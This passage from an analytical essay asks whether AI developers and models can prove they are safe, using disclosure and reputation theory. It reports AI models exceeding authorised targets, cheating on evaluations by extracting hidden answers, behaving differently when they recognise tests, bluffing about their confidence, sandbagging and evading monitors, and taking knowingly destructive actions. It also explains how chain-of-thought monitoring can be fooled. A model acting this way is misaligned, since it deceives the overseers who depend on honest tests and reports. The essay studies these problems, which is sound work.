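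ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The sentence it quotes says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the Accord. Pressure is still a plausible rival explanation for the programme, as it is for the pauses. But it matters less for the programme, because evaluators who are free to publish can reveal a developer's failings regardless of why the developer let them in.

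Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees who, the company says, broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account. Whatever the reason for the firings, frightened employees would tell evaluators less, so a clean report would be weaker evidence of safety.

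Legislation can make audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. A compulsory audit can't show that a developer is willing to let outsiders in, because every developer has to. Its results can still show which developers are competent, if the auditors are independent and have enough access.

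### What does silence mean?

Developers also choose what to publish. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why observers should often treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can publish its score or keep it secret, but can't lie about it. If observers assume that silent developers have the average score of 3, the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The average among the rest is then 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and observers can infer its score from its silence.

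The argument requires observers to know that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden if some silent firms may simply have nothing to report. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer has a result with probability p. In equilibrium, observers treat a silent developer as if its score were

100 × √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p))

and developers hide any result below that number.

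| Chance that a developer has a result | Score that observers infer from silence | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | All |

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, fall between the two theories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards, deception of users, unintended communication between agents, and evasion of monitors. It also includes evaluations by Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute. If OpenAI's next card left out evasion of monitors, readers would know the company could test for it, and they could suspect a bad result. But if a test has never appeared in any card, readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran it. A standard list of tests would make omissions easier to interpret, though errors in the tests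 would remain.

Incidents are closer to Dye's case, because outsiders rarely know whether there is anything to report. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI's report of a breach of a Medicare portal also came late. Until a developer reports a breach, outsiders can't tell whether it has missed the breach, is still investigating it, or is hiding it. A delay is therefore evidence against the developer's competence or its willingness to disclose, but outsiders can't tell which.

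Since July, observers have had more reason to think that any large developer has incidents to report. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the table, raising the probability that a developer has incidents to report from 50% to 90% lowers the score that observers give a silent developer from 41 to 24. Developers with no incidents to report get the lower score too, unless they can prove that they have none.

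Disclosure can also hurt the developer. Bonta's office cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI complained that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In the example, if publishing a result were as bad for each developer as losing 10 points, those with scores below 20 would stay silent even if everyone knew they had results. Penalties for admitting to incidents therefore encourage silence, unless the penalties for hiding them are heavier.

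In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Anyone who discovers an unreported incident can now say that OpenAI broke its own rule, which makes the company easier to hold to account, but this still depends on someone discovering the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoena mostly with public information and redacted messages. The company says it has been transparent and has published its own technical report and an independent one.

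Apollo's terms at OpenAI address the problem that Dye identified. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can announce the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR can also publicly object to redactions at Anthropic. Readers then know that the evidence exists, so they can treat its absence as bad news.

Independent scorecards compare developers on what they publish. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, developers averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The criteria and the mix of companies had changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures openness, not safety. The two may often go together, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies, but a safe developer may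 also withhold information to protect trade secrets.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers' safety practices, and no developer got more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a low grade can reflect poor practice or poor disclosure.

### Why a good record may not be enough

Reputations form over repeated trials, and serious accidents are rare even at careless developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. A year without an accident multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by only 1.09. Starting from even odds, a developer would need 26 such years to reach a reputation of 0.9. A careless developer has a 35% chance of getting through its first ten years without a serious accident.

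Smaller incidents are more common and so provide more evidence, but the number a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July, which probably accounts for part of its long list of incidents. A developer that never looked would report few, so judging developers by the number of incidents they report would reward carelessness.

Harm can also come before reputation has time to work. The threat of lost business restrains a company only if it still needs the business, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. An opportunist in the two-round trust game behaves well in the first round and betrays in the last. A developer about to gain a decisive lead might see itself as in the last round, which is the power shift problem again. Its record would then be weak evidence of what it will do next.

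Evaluators can supply evidence before an accident, but they need to be independent of the developers they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who assesses them. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such social ties would probably have to withdraw.

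Some of these objections have partial answers. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But evaluators still depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending developers, just as a ratings platform may go easy on the sellers who pay its commission.

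Another problem with formal standards is that they encourage developers to do only the minimum required. In Spence's example, nobody gains by getting more schooling than it takes to be taken for a good worker. If a standard requires only an outside evaluator, a careless developer can choose a friendly one, give it a narrow task and meet the standard as easily as a careful developer. On 14 October METR proposed stricter terms, which a careless developer would find much harder to accept. Reuters summarises them as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

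## Can an AI system show that it is safe through its behaviour?

Evaluators who gain access to a developer still have to find out what its models are like. A model's type is its set of lasting dispositions, or what it tends to do across all the situations it might meet, including those no tester has tried. Training fixes these dispositions in billions of numbers called weights, which stay the same until someone trains the model again. Nobody can yet read dispositions reliably from the weights, so evaluators infer them mostly from the model's behaviour. Below, a model is good if it follows its instructions and reports honestly on its work whether or not anyone is testing it, and bad otherwise.

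### Where the reputation models fit and where they strain

Bayes' rule applies to a model's record as it does to a seller's, but the parts of the theory that depend on incentives are harder to transfer. A seller behaves well because a bad record would reduce its sales. A model may have no stake in its reputation, because it doesn't keep the fees it earns and its training may not have given it any goal that a good reputation would serve. If it does have such a goal, the theory of imitation applies directly; otherwise, the prospect of losing customers affects only its developer.

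A bad model can also imitate a good one without intending to. Training strengthens whatever dispositions produce good conduct in tests, even if they don't produce it elsewhere. Suppose 100 candidate models include 50 good ones, 40 bad ones that fail a safety test, and 10 bad ones that behave well only in tests. If the developer discards the 40 that fail, 50 of the remaining 60 models are good, or 83%. Suppose the developer instead retrains those 40 until they pass, and half become good while the other half learn to behave well only in tests. There are now 70 good models instead of 50, but all 100 models pass, so a pass is weaker evidence that a model is good.

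Copies of a model share one track record, and millions of people may use them, so evidence about the model's behaviour builds up much faster than it does for a shop or a restaurant. But the copies also share faults, so a situation that triggers a fault in one could trigger it in all of them.

Each update to an AI system may replace its type, much as a firm can change owners without its customers noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Anyone who judged GPT-5.6 by GPT-5.5's record would have expected slightly better behaviour than they got.

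### How noisy are the measurements?

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

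| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. More tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't resolve how to score cheating, and that choice alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

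Safety measurements can be about as uncertain as time horizons, which measure what a model can do rather than how safely it behaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, has the new model write its own, and counts the bad replies. After release, it compares the forecast with what happened. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

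When OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing many categories. So about one in ten categories with no real change could appear to have changed.

Some results are based on very few cases. OpenAI also tests whether a monitor, a second AI model, can tell from Sol's written reasoning that Sol is about to promise work it can't do later. Sol seemed to do worse than GPT-5.5 on this test, but OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain. Each data point contained only two to five such promises. If a monitor caught four out of five, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

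### Errors that more tests don't remove

More cases would help with that last problem, because random errors average out over independent tests, but an error that depends on the model's type does not. Suppose a good model passes every safety test. A bad model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and misbehaves in one in ten of the others. "Recognises" means only that something about the test changes what the model does. In the table, the model is equally likely to be good or bad before any testing.

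| How often a bad model recognises tests | Reputation after one pass | Reputation after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.53 | Almost 1 |
| 95% of the time, independently for each test | 0.501 | 0.993 |
| 95% chance that it recognises all of them, 5% chance that it recognises none | 0.501 | 0.513 |
| Always | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bad model that always recognises tests passes a thousand of them as easily as one. The two middle rows look the same after a single test but differ after a thousand. A thousand tests nearly settle the question if each one is a separate chance that the model won't recognise it as a test, but they add almost nothing if the model can recognise them all by the same features. Testers therefore gain more from inventing a new kind of test than from repeating an old one.

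A spotless record can be evidence that a model is bad. If good models make mistakes at random in 1% of tests, only about one in 23,000 would get through a thousand tests without a mistake, whereas a bad model that recognised every test and took extra care would always get through.

METR has a similar worry about future models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught incidents through its monitoring and shared them. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models show far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because those models may have learned to evade detection, though they may also simply behave better. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which.

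### Do models recognise tests?

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding relevant facts from a user. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included the possibility that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them, so test awareness may account for part of the improvement.

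Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that recognition is now common.

- When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, and real traffic only 5.4% of the time.
- GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did across a set of tests, according to OpenAI. Impossible coding tasks prompted a lot of this reasoning.
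- Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast.
- Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

These figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which model recognises tests best. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model is bad, because a good model may recognise it and behave exactly as it would have anyway. A model may also act carelessly if it mistakes a real environment for a toy one, as OpenAI points out, so a good model can look bad.

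Recognition makes Astra's best results harder to interpret. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence of a change in conduct on this test but weaker evidence about Astra's conduct elsewhere. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

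### Models that misstate their confidence

Testers could also ask a model about itself. Its assurance that it is safe is weak evidence, since an unsafe model can say the same. Its stated confidence about a task is easier to check, because the task eventually succeeds or fails.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study what happens when an AI agent profits from exaggerating its confidence. A user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which costs 0.5 and always works, or pay the agent 0.1 to try, so delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows which kind of task it has and reports either high or low confidence. Honest agents tell the truth, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees over two rounds. The user finds out whether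 the agent can do a task only if she delegates it.

Honest reporting by everyone can't be an equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to report honestly, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then bluff about hard tasks without damaging its reputation for honesty.

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it. If its reputation is strong enough to survive one, it always bluffs. Now suppose that a failure would lose the user's trust but a success would keep it. Bluffing about a hard task earns a fee now and forfeits the next one with probability 0.85. If the agent gives the first round a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ, it always bluffs when

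δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

or when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. They told it that it was a strategic agent, gave it its true chance of success, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. It reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. At those rates, an agent that gets easy tasks 80% of the time has a 76% chance of success when it reports high confidence, so the user should still delegate. If an agent that gets easy tasks only 20% of the time reported high confidence at the same rates, the chance would be 36%, and the user should refuse.

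The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In cases where a strategic agent should always bluff, it did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

In a second experiment, the model answered maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence was 10 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers simply asked for it, and 19 points above in the game. The game also halved the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers, which made its estimates less informative.

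Arghal and colleagues estimate that, at the bluffing rates from the first experiment, a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. A user who knew exactly how often agents bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

The experiment is evidence that a model can misreport its confidence when it has an incentive to, but not that models do so unprompted. It tested one model, with a formula in place of a human user, and the amount of bluffing changed with the prompt's wording. Arghal and colleagues argue that ordinary training could unintentionally create a similar incentive, because training on human feedback can make models manipulative or flattering.

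### Evidence from deployment

Models seem unable to tell OpenAI's replayed conversations from real use, which is an important advantage over traditional tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, a similar share to that for real traffic. The method would also have revealed, before release, a new kind of misconduct in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

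Simulation is harder when a model uses tools, because another model has to imitate the files and websites that the tools would access. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol try to pick the real session over a simulated one. It chose the simulated session 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Rare failures are a more serious limit. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. If copies of the model then handle a billion conversations, about 100 will fail. Past conversations may also contain nothing like the situations a more capable model will face.

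Outside evaluators have less data because real conversations are private. When OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That is still accurate enough for a rough check of a developer's claims.

Testers also have to notice misconduct when it occurs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which monitors use to detect some kinds of misconduct. If monitors caught, hypothetically, 80% of Sol's misconduct but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. Forkast's report that monitors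 find Astra easier to judge than Sol when they see only the models' actions, and not their reasoning, is evidence against so large a drop in detection.

### Unannounced tests

Testers can mix tests with ordinary work without saying which is which. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) work out when random audits should deter an AI agent from making false reports. This depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the penalty, as with Fearon's tax audits. If true and false reports take the same effort to write and the penalty is four times the gain, audits need to catch only one false report in five. They tried such audits on two AI agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. Few bad deals got through at any level of auditing. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this more to the requirement that the trader make specific claims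 the manager could check than to the audits.

Penalties can't deter a model that has no stake in the outcome, but unannounced tests can still provide good evidence about it. As long as nothing in the tests changes how the model behaves, its behaviour in them is a fair sample of its behaviour at work.

A bad model is harder to judge when it has a stake in being trusted. If it treats every task as a possible test, it may behave well in all of them. Users benefit while this lasts, but testers learn nothing about what the model would do if it were sure nobody was checking.

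Some situations are also hard to stage. A tester can easily invent a customer's complaint, but can't give a model a real chance to shut down a power grid, and faking one convincingly would take far more work. The most dangerous kinds of misconduct are therefore likely to be among the hardest to test without the model noticing.

### Inspecting internal states

If recognising a test leaves a trace inside the model, testers could give less weight to the tests it recognised. The easiest place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model didn't always put its awareness of tests into words.

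A model may also be able to alter its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to change its reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in 1.3% of long samples, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says Astra has more control. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. These tests measure what Astra can do under instruction, not what it tends to do, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

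Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that this analysis found signs that Claude Mythos Preview was treating its situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

Activations may also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation, which can look the same from outside. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and Anthropic says its internal analysis indicates that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Better instructions might prevent a mistake, but they would do less about a model's disposition to break rules it already represents correctly.

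To interpret activations, researchers need examples where they already know the answer. They can build models with deliberate faults and check whether their methods find the faults. But faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may look different inside the model.

Training can spoil this evidence too. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their chains of thought, because doing so would pressure them to conceal their intentions. If a developer penalised suspicious activations, it could likewise end up with a model whose activations no longer looked suspicious but which behaved no better. A developer that wants to use internal evidence to judge its models therefore has to avoid using it to train them.
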